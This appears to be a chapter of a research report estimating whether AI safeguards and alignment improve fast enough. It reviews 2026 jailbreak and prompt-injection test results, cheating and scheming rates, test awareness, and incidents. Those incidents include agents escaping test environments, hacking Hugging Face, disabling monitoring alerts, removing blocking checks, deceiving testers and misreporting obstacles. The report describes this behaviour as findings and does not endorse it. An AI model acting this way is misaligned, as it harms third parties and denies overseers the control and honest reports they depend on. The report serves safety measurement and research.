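AISI tested the safeguards of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July 2026. According to OpenAI's system card, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as discovering vulnerabilities, apparently without making it less capable. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

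"Within hours" may be an improvement on the 10 minutes that Davies gave for harms outside biology, but the tests are too different to estimate a halving time from them. AISI's testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, and they could immediately see how it had classified each message. Real attackers have no such access and would presumably take longer.

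FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, found no universal jailbreak when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in that family. The group ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). It counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one of five areas, including biology and cybersecurity.

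| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | above $14,200 |

The same model withstood 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks, but AISI's experts broke its safeguards within hours, so a measure of robustness means little without a description of the attacker. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) warns that its prices are based on a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's tools. Expertise made a large difference even within that study. Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 in 1,000 attempts, while expert-guided attacks found 385 in 500.

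The cost of a jailbreak differs by a factor of at least 245, or 7.9 halvings, between the models with the weakest and strongest safeguards. In the base case, safeguards would need 27 months to improve that much. An attacker who is refused can undo those 27 months of progress by switching to another company's model, provided that it is capable enough for the attack. As with separate routes to catastrophe, the trend that eventually matters is the one at the developer with the weakest safeguards among those whose models are capable enough. FAR.AI considers this fixable because other developers already use defences against every weakness it found. If the developers with weaker safeguards copied those defences, the cost of the cheapest jailbreak would jump, but only once.

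### Failure rates by model generation

OpenAI's system card gives results for several generations of models on the same tests. Some tests cover prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page, to make the agent work for the attacker. Others cover biology questions that the model should refuse. The table shows failure rates for the models alone, without the monitoring that accompanies them in use.

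| Failure | GPT-5.1, Nov 2025 | GPT-5.2, Dec 2025 | GPT-5.4, early 2026 | GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked through a connected service | 35.1% | 2.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Hijacked through search or other tools | 57.7% | 43.2% | 30.3% | not given | 9.0% |
| Unsafe answer to a severe biology request | not given | 10.0% | 3.9% | 4.2% | 5.7% |
| Unsafe answer to a dual-use biology request | not given | 7.9% | 4.5% | 7.4% | 8.9% |
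| Refusal of a harmless biology request | not given | 15.2% | 30.4% | 8.3% | 1.1% |

The rate of hijackings through search and other tools fell from 43.2% to 9.0% in seven months, a halving time of 3.1 months. This is slightly faster than the base case requires, but too slow if the number of agents also doubles every year, which would require a halving time of 2.7 months. The rate in the first row fell even faster, but that test is now too easy to measure further progress.

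The test uses known attacks, and real attackers will invent others once those stop working. An agent may also face many attacks. If it faces ten, each with an independent chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 99.6% at GPT-5.2's failure rate and 61% at GPT-5.6 Sol's. The failure rate per attack falls by a factor of nearly five, but the probability that an agent is compromised falls by a factor of only 1.6. The measured rate would represent catastrophic hazard only if attackers got few attempts at each agent that controls something dangerous and their new attacks worked no better than the tested ones.

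Progress in biology was much slower. Unsafe answers to severe requests fell from 10.0% to 5.7% over the same seven months, a halving time of 8.6 months, and all of the improvement had occurred by GPT-5.4. Failures on dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, ended slightly above where they began. The refusal rates for harmless requests, in the last row of the table, suggest why. GPT-5.4 had the lowest failure rates but refused almost a third of harmless requests, and later models were more useful to biologists but somewhat less safe. A refusal rate can therefore change because a developer chose a different balance between safety and usefulness, without getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

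Classifiers are a second layer of protection, separate from the model, that check what users ask and what the model answers, and block whatever looks dangerous. OpenAI's classifiers for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology examples in a deliberately difficult test and 80.6% of the cyber examples. If the model and classifiers failed independently, and the two biology tests were equally hard, about 0.3% of severe requests would get past both (5.7% for the model × 5.2% for the classifiers). OpenAI trains the two layers separately to make their failures less alike, but a universal jailbreak defeats both at once. OpenAI says the reasoning model that makes the final blocking decision performed about as well as the one used with GPT-5.5, so that part of the system shows no sign of rapid improvement.

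The system card reports two other large apparent gains, but neither gives a halving time. OpenAI reports that its new cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity. Part of that increase may come from stricter filtering of legitimate users, which OpenAI acknowledges is a drawback. The best universal jailbreak from its automated search succeeded on 10.0% of a set of cyber tasks at first and on none after OpenAI added further protections. This shows that OpenAI can fix a flaw it knows about, but not how many unknown flaws remain.

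External testers face a related problem, because developers adjust their filters after release. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that models' refusal scores on biology questions changed from one day to the next. A trend based on two tests could look quite different if either had been run a week later.

The fastest recent improvement is in refusals of cyber misuse. In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Failures fell from 41% to 8.5% in the eight weeks between releases, a halving time of 0.8 months. Some of this improvement may come from defences against familiar attacks, since OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company checks Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier testing.

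Without safeguards, Astra is also much more dangerous than GPT-5.6 Sol. Its success rate on AISI's hardened cyber range could be anywhere from five to a thousand times as high. A fivefold rise would roughly cancel the improvement in refusals. If the rise was larger, the hazard from attacks on well-defended networks grew between the two models, even though refusals improved four times as fast as the base case requires.

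### Open-weight models

None of these safeguards is reliable once users can download a model, and the developer cannot fix flaws in copies it no longer controls. The same would be true of a stolen model. According to the published summary of Davies's talk, open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

This sets a lower limit on the residual share. By the previous section's estimate, open-weight models carry 36% to 55% of the frontier's unprotected cyber hazard. Perfect safeguards on every closed model would leave that share in place, so they would provide a one-time reduction of only 0.9 to 1.5 halvings. The base case requires that much improvement every three to five months. After the reduction, hazard would grow again as fast as open-weight models improved. The experts who forecast epidemic risk avoided this limit by assuming that companies would keep their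 models' weights private.

The delay is still useful, but only if organisations use it to strengthen their defences, for example by repairing software or tightening the screening of DNA orders. AISI describes it as an "adaptation buffer", a period of months in which defenders know what the strongest models can do and most attackers cannot yet use them.

Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of an open model by filtering its training data. In October 2026, AISI found that this worked well for open-weight protein models and left other abilities largely intact, but that further training by users might restore the removed knowledge. Closed models can have a similar weakness if the developer lets customers train them further. Help Net Security cites a Stanford finding that such training defeated the guardrails of two older models, Claude Haiku in 72% of cases and GPT-4o in 57%.

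### The falling price of an attack

Expert hours are a poor measure of the effort needed to break a safeguard if a machine can do the expert's work. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. FAR.AI's figure of $58 for a jailbreak is also the cost of an automated search, and seven hours of an expert's time would be expensive by comparison.

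Developers can also automate the search for jailbreaks. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to look for universal ones in GPT-5.6, and it keeps searching after release. At an assumed $1 an hour, that comes to more than $700,000, about 50 times the $14,200 that FAR.AI gives as the minimum cost of breaking the same model. Few criminals could match that budget, though a government could. Even so, AISI's experts kept finding jailbreaks that OpenAI's search had missed.

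An attacker's cost is the amount of work multiplied by the price of that work. Suppose the price halves every 2.2 months, the rough figure from AISI's cyber range tests. If the work needed to find a jailbreak doubles every 1.1 months, as the 40-fold result implies, the attacker's cost still doubles every 2.2 months. Suppose instead that the work doubles only every 3 months, as it would if the two models in AISI's comparison came from developers with very different standards. The cost then halves about every 8 months, even though each new model takes more work to break than the last.

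## Alignment tests across model generations

Filters and refusals make a model harder to misuse, but they do little if the model acts against the wishes of its user or developer. Alignment tests measure how often this happens by giving the model tasks in which it could lie, break a rule or exceed its permissions. If the harm from each lapse grows with capability, the lapse rate is a residual share, and in the base case it must halve every 3.4 months.

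Some researchers retrain one model and compare its behaviour before and after. Others run the same test on successive models. Only the second method can show a trend, but retraining has produced the most impressive numbers.

### Training one model against covert actions

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that studies deception by AI systems, published an experiment on scheming, in which a model appears to cooperate while hiding its real aims. They counted covert actions, such as withholding information the user would want. They then used a method called deliberative alignment to teach models to reason about written principles against covert conduct before acting. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from about 13% to about 0.4%.

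That is a 32-fold fall, or five halvings, which the base case requires every 17 months. But it is a one-time gain, so we can't calculate a halving time from it. To keep to the base case, researchers would need an equally powerful new method each time, and each one would have to remove failures that the earlier ones had left.

The improvement also has to carry over to stronger models. BrainAI Pro's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) warned that the field was unprepared for models that recognise when they are being tested or trained and whose reasoning is opaque.

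### Cheating rates from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* comes closer to showing a trend. Models had to hack a simulated computer system to find a hidden string of characters while following stated rules. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model left the permitted scope or did something the rules prohibited. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. A separate language model read each run's reasoning and actions and flagged violations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the cheating rates.

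| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The cheating rate fell from 14.1% for GPT-5.4 to 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol about four months later, dropping and then rising again in between. This implies a halving time of about two years. To keep pace with the base case, GPT-5.6 Sol would have needed a cheating rate of only 6.3%.

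The counts are too small to show whether cheating is becoming more or less common. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs. If AISI ran the other models equally often, the results are consistent with anything from the cheating rate halving every 6 months to it doubling every 13 months. Halving every 6 months would be roughly fast enough if hazard were half as sensitive to capability as the base case assumes, but too slow in the base case.

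The two Claude models belong to different size classes, so they don't form a sequence of generations. Mythos Preview, the more capable of the two, cheated less often. Across developers, AISI found no clear tendency for cheating to rise or fall with capability.

AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cheating. If it missed the same share for every model, the halving time would not change, but stronger models may be better at hiding what they do. If the monitor caught 90% of GPT-5.4's cheating and 75% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, the true rates would be 15.7% and 16.8%, so cheating would have risen slightly.

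Whether a new model cheats more than its predecessor also depends on the tasks used to test it. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol broke rules or exploited loopholes more than any public model it had evaluated, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, but in AISI's tests it cheated less than GPT-5.4. Cheating also obscures the growth in capability that safeguards have to match. METR could not reliably measure the model's time horizon, which was about 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours when it counted as success. If time horizons double every 4.2 months, the gap between those figures equals about 19 months of progress.

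### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

Developers publish their own alignment results in the system cards for new models. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-5.6 tended more than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. Part of the evidence came from deployment simulation, in which researchers take real conversations with an older model and have the new one respond instead. In about one in 400 coding tasks from OpenAI staff, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Transformer's examples are uploading sensitive data to unapproved services and making up research results.

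OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The models were released eight weeks apart, which implies a halving time of about 1.8 months, nearly twice as fast as the base case requires. But if the number of tasks doubled over the same period, the total number of flags would not have fallen.

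The next two versions did not continue the improvement. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release after internal testing. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessors, used outside tools and services without permission, and was dishonest with testers about what it had done. OpenAI did release GPT-6.2 Astra, which system card excerpts discussed in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describe as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports.

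| Comparison | What OpenAI or AISI measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Actions that users would object to, in simulated coding tasks | Considerably worse |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | Higher-severity flags in simulated coding tasks | About half as many |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | Unrequested attacks in AISI's simulations | 6.3% to 29.2% of runs |
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and adherence to instructions | Worse, and OpenAI cancelled the release |
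| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | Most of OpenAI's alignment tests | About the same |

These results don't show a steady decline. If GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved twice as often as GPT-5.5, for instance, then the rate only returned to its spring level with GPT-6 Astra and stayed there with GPT-6.2 Astra. The base case requires a four- to fivefold fall over those seven or eight months. The blogger thezvi argues that GPT-6.2 Astra's "similar scores indicate we are losing ground", because he expects the challenge to get harder and tests to become more misleading.

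The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a developer can catch a bad result before release. It also means that a series of released models leaves out some of the worst ones. Suppose a company trains four models with lapse rates of 4%, 3%, 6% and 2%, and cancels the third. The public sees a steady improvement from 4% to 3% to 2%, although the third model was worse than the first. Cancelling the release removes the hazard from public use but does not undo any hazard from testing the model or using it inside the company.

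Anthropic's reports are generally favourable. According to Tangermann's *Anthropic Safety Researchers Run Into Trouble*, it called Claude Sonnet 4.5 its "most aligned model yet" and claimed a "substantial" reduction in deception and power-seeking. It again reported better alignment for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*. It still rated the risk from misalignment as "low" for Mythos 5.2, released in November, and thezvi tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Without numbers, these statements fit almost any halving time. Every model could be the most aligned yet if each were 2% better than the last, and the hazard could double several times within a category as broad as "low".

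### Unrequested attacks by GPT-6 Astra

AISI also tested whether models would carry out simulated supply-chain attacks on third parties outside their authorised task. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people will install. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. In some runs, GPT-6 Astra invented identities and dealt with simulated software developers to get its code accepted. The models had no access to real systems.

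The rate rose 4.6-fold in eight weeks, while the flags in OpenAI's coding simulation halved. Both results can be right, because ordinary coding tasks rarely give a model a reason to attack anyone. A model can behave better on those tasks while behaving worse in the rarer situations where an attack would help it finish a task. A catastrophe probably depends more on behaviour in those rarer situations.

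GPT-5.5 completed no such attacks, but AISI tested it in fewer runs. Zero attacks in 50 runs, for example, would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%, so GPT-5.5 may have differed little from GPT-5.6 Sol.

The completion rate combines willingness with skill. The published rates could arise even if GPT-6 Astra were no more willing to attack than GPT-5.6 Sol. For example, both models might have attempted an attack in 35% of runs, with 18% of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts and 83% of GPT-6 Astra's succeeding. Combining the two is a flaw when measuring alignment but an advantage when estimating hazard, because a real attack also needs both. A rate that includes skill is closer to hazard per task than to a residual share, so with constant exposure it would have to halve only every 24 months. The published rate rose between the two models, so it failed to meet even this easier standard.

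The behaviour fell substantially when AISI told GPT-6 Astra that anything not specifically listed was out of scope. Some of the attacks may therefore have come from a loose reading of the task, which users can correct if they remember to state the limits every time. But Financial Express also reports that the model often recognised the scope in its reasoning and went beyond it anyway, and better instructions may not fix that.

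### How often and how badly

A constant rate of misbehaviour becomes more dangerous as models become more capable. AISI makes this point about its own results, since stronger models may cheat in ways that do more damage and are harder to detect. If the harm from an average lapse doubles every 4 months, GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating rate of 12.6% would have to fall to 0.2% within two years to keep the expected harm per task constant, and to 0.1% to follow the falling ceiling.

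Counting lapses gives very different acts equal weight. In one of AISI's tests, a configuration mistake made the task impossible. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. In a table of cheating rates, that run counts the same as one in which a model searches the internet for the answer.

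Weighting lapses by severity can reverse a trend. Suppose an older model looks up the answer in 10 of 100 runs, and a newer one looks it up in 5 and attacks the testing system in 1. Lapses fall from 10 to 6, but if an attack is 100 times as harmful as looking up an answer, total harm rises from 10 units to 105. OpenAI's separate count of higher-severity flags addresses part of this problem, but the most severe lapses are the rarest, so their trend is the hardest to measure.

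Cheating rates can stand for catastrophic hazard only if a model's tendency to cheat also rises and falls with its tendency to do something far worse. There is evidence on both sides. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a 2025 experiment in which Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code. The model then behaved immorally in general, for example by suggesting theft as a way to make money. If training commonly spreads bad behaviour this way, a model with minor lapses is more likely to have major ones.

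In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic got a different result when they trained a version of Claude, nicknamed Hacker Opus, on the worst training tasks they could find. According to Astral Codex Ten, many such tasks are malformed or impossible, so they mainly teach a model to cheat. Hacker Opus readily hacked and gamed tests, but it was no worse than the regular model on tasks unrelated to hacking, benchmarks or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape to the open internet.

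The cheating rate may still be a useful measure of catastrophic hazard, because Anthropic could get Hacker Opus to do those things by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible. A tendency that seems limited to tests could therefore appear wherever a model treats its work as a test, which is not rare now that AI companies increasingly give agents automatically scored tasks.

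### When models recognise a test

Alignment tests are useful only if models behave in them roughly as they do elsewhere. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, a post from early December 2026, warns that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial. Stronger models notice synthetic data, inconsistent tool responses, and obstacles that seem deliberately placed. Even simulations built from real conversations can contain such clues.

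Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised many of its alignment tests and "would generally behave unusually well" afterwards, according to the system card quoted by Tangermann. By contrast, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models at OpenAI all did worse in a test of whether agents respect warnings than in similar situations in real use.

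The gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned being in a test in 57% to 84% of test cases, compared with 5% to 24% of cases in real use. Success depended heavily on what the model thought the test was for. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they mistook the warning for an attack.

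Hsu and Arnesen then ran an experiment to check what caused the gap. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose shifted its success rate substantially, up or down. The tests matched real cases only approximately, and six models is a small sample, but the experiment makes it unlikely that differences in difficulty alone explain the gap.

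This can create a false trend. Models in the study succeeded 46.1% of the time overall and failed 53.9% of the time. If the next generation guessed the purpose correctly every time and otherwise behaved the same, failures would fall to 38.7%. With four months between generations, the failure rate would appear to halve about every 8 months, with no improvement in how the models respond to real warnings.

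The size of the gap between test results and real use also matters when scores stay the same. If two models both succeed in half of their tests, but one does 10 points better in real use and the other 37 points better, they fail 40% and 13% of the time in real use. The test would not show this threefold difference, which equals more than five months of the improvement that the base case requires. Tests can still help to rank models, and OpenAI found that those with better test scores tended to do better in production too. But a halving time depends on the ratio between scores, which can be wrong even when the ranking is correct.

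A small experiment on Anthropic's models suggests how large the distortion could be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put two models in a honeypot, a test environment with a tempting chance to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Prompt | Fable 5.1 cheats | Fable 5.2 cheats | Implied halving time |
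|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of a benchmark | 57% | 34% | 3.1 months |
| Benchmark mentioned | 53% | 7% | 0.8 months |

The halving times assume ten weeks between releases. Without the added line, progress would be slightly faster than the base case requires, and adding the line would make it appear about four times as fast. The work took a couple of days, and the author calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 may have recognised some honeypots even without the added line. The author also found that Fable 5.2 sometimes misdescribed its own solution, so a correct finding of cheating looked at first like a grader's error.

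Researchers could in principle correct for test awareness if they could measure it. They usually look for signs of it in the model's written reasoning, but that evidence is getting weaker as models gain more control over what they write there. When OpenAI told models to make a particular change to their reasoning, GPT-5.5 complied in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%, according to Financial Express. A model with that much control might leave out any mention of a test. Anthropic accepts in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

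In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) note that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of alignment tests, but think current models still offer a chance to study the problem directly. That chance may not last long. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) describes how Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

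### Changing tests and rising capability

Developers also keep changing their tests. OpenAI introduced a new set of alignment tests with GPT-6 Astra and updated some of them within three weeks of its release. It also retired its older tests of hijacking through connected services and search tools because recent models had become too good at them. These changes are reasonable, but they make it impossible to trace a long-term trend in the published scores. OpenAI warns against comparing scores from older system cards directly with the latest ones.

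A statistician could link scores from different tests the way economists link price indexes. If GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra take one test, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra take a newer one, each test gives a ratio between two models' scores. Multiplying the ratios gives the change from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra. This works only if both tests measure the same tendency. OpenAI's figures for older models may also come from later versions of those models, which can make a new model's improvement look smaller than it would against the versions first released.

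Better scores may also reflect greater capability instead of better alignment. A more capable model understands complicated instructions better, so it breaks fewer rules by accident. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 10% of runs, with 8% of runs due to misunderstanding and 2% due to deliberate violation. If each new generation halves the misunderstandings but doesn't change the deliberate violations, the total falls from 10% to 6%, then 4%, then 3%. If a generation lasts four months, the first drop would appear to show violations halving every 5.4 months. But the total can never fall below 2%, and the deliberate violations may be the ones that matter for a catastrophe.

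If accidents cause the hazard, safety gains that come from greater capability are real progress, because an agent that deletes a hospital's records after misreading a command does as much damage as one that deletes them on purpose. Each advance in capability would then provide some of the required safety improvement without further work. AISI's cheating rates show no sign of this benefit, since the stronger models did not consistently cheat less. That also makes the cheating rates a better test of alignment than a score that rises whenever a model gets smarter.

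Fixed tests also miss undiscovered faults, because developers usually write a test after they have found a problem. To look for unknown faults, OpenAI gives auditor agents large amounts of computing power and has them vary tasks and environments until the model being tested misbehaves. OpenAI says these agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing records to replace lost ones.

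Such audits could yield a better trend than fixed tests do. Developers could give the same auditors the same budget for each new model and record how much computing power the auditors needed to find a severe failure, much as AISI measures the hours needed to find a jailbreak. The auditors' skill would have to stay constant, because better auditors would find more failures even if the models had not changed. OpenAI plans to share more results from this work.

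### How much training can change

The flat trend in cheating rates may be weak evidence of what is possible. AISI concludes that the details of a model's training, including its alignment training, substantially affect how much it cheats. Hacker Opus supports this, because Anthropic produced its behaviour by choosing bad training tasks. If bad tasks teach models to cheat, developers can repair or remove those tasks without waiting for a smarter model.

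OpenAI is relying on the same idea. According to Engadget, it said after cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra that it would keep the same base model for future versions of GPT-6, look for the root cause of the deception and train further by rewarding correct behaviour. GPT-6.2 Astra presumably shares that base, and its alignment scores were close to those of GPT-6 Astra. So training can probably repair a bad model within a couple of months, though here it seems only to have restored the earlier level of alignment.

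Developers cannot reduce cheating much by copying whoever does best. Every model in AISI's study tried to cheat in at least 7.8% of runs, and the highest rate was only 1.8 times the lowest. That gap is less than one halving, or about three months of the required improvement. For jailbreaks, the gap is at least 7.9 halvings. A large improvement in alignment would need methods that were not used on any of the models in AISI's study, or much better use of the known ones.

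The training that cut o3's covert actions 32-fold is the best evidence that such methods exist. AISI is more cautious about cheating, noting that researchers reported this kind of behaviour in frontier models more than a year ago and developers still haven't removed it. Developers also keep adding training tasks to make models more capable, and each new batch can bring cheating back if some of the tasks reward it. In the base case, the next 32-fold improvement would be due by February 2027, and it would have to hold in models that recognise tests more readily than o3 did.

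## Incidents, monitoring and security at AI companies

Models may recognise alignment tests, so records of real incidents are a useful check on the results. The AI Incident Database is an open collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025. That is a doubling time of

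T = 12 × ln 2 / ln(362/233) = 19 months

Growth was almost the same a year earlier, when the count rose by 56.4%, according to RockCyber's *AI incident and benchmark trends*. The 95% range for the 2025 doubling time is 14 to 30 months, counting only random variation.

If catastrophic hazard were proportional to this count, it would be rising, while the falling ceiling requires it to halve every 24 months. After two years of growth at the 2025 rate, hazard would be 2.4 times its starting level and almost five times the ceiling.

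### Incidents per use

People also give AI systems many more tasks each year, so the risk per task may be falling while the total risk rises. If the number of tasks doubled in 2025, incidents per task fell by 22%. The table covers the range of growth in exposure that seemed reasonable earlier, from a doubling every 6 months to a doubling every 2 years.

| Tasks double every | Incidents per task | Halving time that the ceiling requires |
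|---|---|---|
| 6 months | halve every 8.8 months | 4.8 months |
| 12 months | halve every 33 months | 8 months |
| 24 months | double every 7.4 years | 12 months |

A company could truthfully report a falling rate of incidents per task in the first two rows. But faster growth in use raises the standard for that rate by exactly as much as it improves the rate, so the shortfall is the same in every row. Changing the denominator does not affect whether the total is rising.

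In a survey by the AI Index and McKinsey, the share of organisations that reported any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, so there was no decline from which to calculate a halving time. Among the organisations that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%.

### What the counts miss

The database depends on what people notice and report. Human editors review each submission, and Stanford HAI notes that coverage leans toward English-language media and highly visible cases. The OECD runs an automated monitor that searches news in many languages. The monitor recorded an average of 326 incidents a month over the six months to January 2026, about 11 times the AI Incident Database's rate for 2025.

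Growing press interest could explain the whole rise. If the database captured 10% of incidents in 2024 and 20% in 2025, the true number fell from 2,330 to 1,810. However, editors keep adding old cases, and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the figures for past years continue to change. If the latest year is the least complete, the published counts understate growth.

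A larger problem is that most incidents have little to do with catastrophe. The AI Index's examples from 2025 include antisemitic posts by the chatbot Grok, romance scams that used faked videos of a Chinese actor, and fake websites that imitated a bankrupt fabric retailer. These did harm, but a doubling of such incidents would not mean that the risk of a catastrophe, such as an engineered epidemic, had doubled. A count of severe incidents would be more useful. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes an attempt to sort the database's reports with language models. MIT's researchers were still comparing the models with expert reviewers.

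A good record on minor failures can be reassuring until a major one occurs. By March 2026, OpenAI had spent five months using a language model to monitor its internal coding agents. It had checked tens of millions of conversations with no alerts at the highest severity, according to Blockchain News' *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*. If the total was 20 million, the rate of conversations that would trigger such an alert was probably below one in 7 million. Four months later, OpenAI's agents broke into another company during cybersecurity tests, which this monitoring did not cover. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some consequential failures may be too rare to appear in routine use, or may occur only under conditions that its existing tests do not create.

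### The Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which Amodei used to argue for slower progress, is the best-documented case of a developer losing control of its agents. OpenAI gives the chronology in an August technical report. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill in an environment that should have had no internet access. Most of the activity came from an internal research model, and a smaller part came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

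| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet during training | An internal team noticed at around that time |
| 26–27 June | Took over an internal software server | Received an alert within a day, but let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the same server | Took it offline, fixed the known flaws and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | Did not notice |
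| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19–20 July | Gained further access inside OpenAI | Received an alert, connected it to the breach and began containment |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Starting from one server, they gained administrator access to several clusters in under 13 hours. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, found that more than 1,000 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised board and more than 700 had joined the attack, according to The Western Journal's *OpenAI Program Escaped, Went on Hacking Spree, Exposed Other Company’s Confidential Info*.

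OpenAI took 11 days to detect the July escape and another day to link it to Hugging Face, which had already announced the breach on 16 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. That is fair for the July escape, but better monitoring reduces hazard only if people act on what it finds, and slow detection does not explain the earlier failures. The June alert came within a day, but the on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the test. In early July, the staff who responded found a serious compromise, but their leaders did not grasp how much the agents were communicating.

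### Other escapes

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI searched its older records and found more cases of agents leaving their test environments. None of the agents appears to have left the company's internal network, according to Techlusive's *OpenAI uncovers more AI agent escapes while probing Hugging Face security breach* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. At about the same time, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to the systems of three real companies during cybersecurity tests. An outside partner's configuration mistake had left the internet connection open. Anthropic said Claude mistook the systems for part of the test because it had been told it had no internet access.

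These cases differ in how much evidence they provide about alignment. Claude misread its situation, while OpenAI's agents worked around restrictions to cheat. Containment failed equally badly in both cases, since a model attacked a company unconnected to the test and the model's developer did not stop it.

Ordinary internal work has also produced failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused staff access to a long-running model because it failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened or turned off monitoring alerts during two internal coding tasks. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) quotes the company as saying it did not "yet have a satisfying explanation".

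The number of known escapes depends on how hard companies look for them. OpenAI found several only because the July breach made it search, and a developer that never checked its records would appear to be the safest. A trend calculated from these counts would therefore be unreliable.

### Containment against stronger agents

On 8 May, an agent tried to reach the internet through OpenAI's internal software server and failed. Within three weeks other agents had succeeded, and two months after the first attempt agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had not weakened the barrier in that time and had repaired part of it on 5 and 6 July, but agents had reached the internet again by 8 July, a day after the tests resumed.

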